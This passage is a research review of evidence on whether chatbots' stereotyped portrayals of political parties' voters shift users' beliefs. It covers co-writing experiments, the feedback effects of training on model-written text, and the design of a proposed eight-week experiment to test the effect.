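A stereotype could have a larger effect than this treatment because it doesn't need to argue for anything, so users may be slower to notice it. But its effect could also be smaller, because a user may encounter a chatbot's picture of Harbour voters less often than the participants encountered arguments about basic income. The stereotype could appear whenever someone mentions a party, which doesn't happen often. The covert chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of its conversations. Conversations about politics and social issues of every kind made up 5.75% of those with Claude, and most of these probably don't describe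 a party's voters.

Also, the covert chatbot always contradicted the user, whereas a stereotype of the other party often agrees with what the user already thinks. A chatbot that remembers its user may be more likely to agree in this way, since an audit of real ChatGPT accounts found that memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. Some evidence suggests that agreement does little to strengthen people's views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which conversations with AI made people less confident of their views for up to 21 days, but didn't make them more confident even when the AI was told to strengthen those views.

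### Writing with a model's help

People who write with a biased model tend to adopt its position. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested continuations favouring one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions, surveyed afterwards, had shifted the same way.

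In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts among 2,582 people on topics including the death penalty. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift.

The one writing experiment that is mainly about portrayal, rather than about assistants that push a position, found no effect. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023), Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues had 231 students write reviews of each other's work in German, some with suggestions from a language model. The reviews written with the model's help contained no more gender bias than the others. The study was fairly small and used a classroom exercise, so it doesn't rule out an effect on a campaign leaflet, but it is a reason not to assume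 that writers copy every association a model has.

Nobody seems to have tested whether stereotypes in AI-drafted political text survive the writer's editing and change what readers think. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, so such stereotypes would have many chances to reach readers. Labels may not protect those readers. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling a message as AI-generated made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

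### When model-written text trains the next model

If a model exaggerates the difference between two parties' voters, and its text becomes part of the next model's training data, the exaggeration could grow. How much depends on the share of model-written text, *s*:

gap in the new training text = (1 − s) × real gap + s × gap in the old model's text

Suppose the real gap is 1, human writers describe it accurately, and every model exaggerates the gap in its training text by half. The first model, trained only on human text, describes a gap of 1.5. If a fifth of the next model's training text comes from the first one, the gap in that text is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1, and the second model describes a gap of 1.65. If this repeats with each new model, the described gap levels off at about 1.71, so the feedback makes the problem only slightly worse. But if half the text comes from models, it levels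 off at 3.

The example leaves out any filtering developers do on their data. It also assumes that human writers stay accurate, which they might not if they believe the models' output.

Experiments on small models show that feedback can happen. In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political news text written by its own earlier versions, and it leaned further right over successive rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained this way first lose what is rare in the original data. Small parties such as Harbour could therefore disappear from what such models write about politics.

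But both experiments relied heavily on model-written text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models don't collapse when model-written text is added to the original human text instead of replacing it. Adding text is closer to how the web grows. No one has shown that a political stereotype in a commercial chatbot got worse because an earlier chatbot had spread it.

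### What nobody has tested

Most of these experiments test arguments for a position. None repeatedly shows people a stereotyped portrayal of a party, its leaders or its voters and then measures what they think of those people. There seems to be no such experiment with a language model, so it is speculation to claim either that chatbots' political stereotypes are changing public opinion or that they are harmless.

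A few experiments come close to testing whether these portrayals change people's views. In a side test, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. Among 2,922 participants, the favourable version improved opinions of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A one-sided description can therefore affect opinions for weeks when people are assigned the topic, but this test didn't involve descriptions of a group of people.

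Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people who thought a message supporting the other side came from AI felt less animosity towards that side than those who thought a person had written it. But the messages were arguments, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of insulting descriptions. The experiment in which a chatbot played a Republican and corrected Democrats' beliefs about green products shows that an accurate portrayal can help.

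The best precedent comes from image search. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson (2015) changed the proportion of women in sets of pictures of people at work. This shifted viewers' estimates of how many women do the job by about 7% on average. The effect is small, but it is relevant here because viewers changed their estimates without being given an argument.

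### An experiment that would fill the gap

The eight-week study provides most of the template. Participants would get used to a full-featured chatbot for four weeks and then use one of three versions for eight weeks:

- an unmodified chatbot
- a chatbot that exaggerates, describing each party's voters as about twice as different from the other's as surveys show, in sentences such as "Republican voters are rich"
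- a chatbot that gives the survey figures, in sentences such as "about 2% of Republicans earn over $250,000"

Doubling the gap is realistic, since recent models playing voters produced a gap 1.4 to 2.2 times its true size. The chatbot that exaggerates should do so for both parties and never recommend a policy or a candidate, because otherwise the experiment would be testing persuasion again.

Researchers could ensure exposure by giving participants a weekly task that involves a party's voters, such as finding out who supports each candidate in a local race. A fourth group could use the exaggerating chatbot without these tasks, to show how much exaggeration reaches people in normal use. A separate test could apply the same method to leaders, but it would need invented politicians or carefully matched records.

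The main outcome should be what participants believe about the parties' supporters, measured with Ahler and Sood's questions about their make-up and similar questions about their opinions. The researchers should also measure how warmly participants feel about the other side and whether they would mind having one of its supporters as a neighbour. The scholarship test, in which people choose between applicants from different parties, would show whether any change in these attitudes affects how participants treat someone. Finally, participants should describe a typical supporter of the other party in their own words, without the chatbot. If those who used the exaggerating version wrote more stereotyped descriptions, the model's portrayal would have changed what people say.

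Such an experiment would need to be large. With 2,566 people completing the final survey, Velez and colleagues estimated the covert effect with a standard error of 0.018. An experiment usually has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.05 standard deviations. The same chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 would require about 5,600 people in two groups, or 8,500 in three, if the new questions were equally precise. The weekly tasks should make the effect larger, which would reduce the sample needed.

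Participants should answer the questions before the eight weeks, halfway through, at the end, and again three weeks and three months later. The three-week results could be compared with those of studies that found effects lasting that long, and the three-month results would show whether participants still believed a stereotype well after the conversations had ended. The researchers would have to wait until after the last survey to tell participants which descriptions were exaggerated, and should then give everyone the real figures. Ahler and Sood's results suggest that these corrections would undo at least some of the harm.
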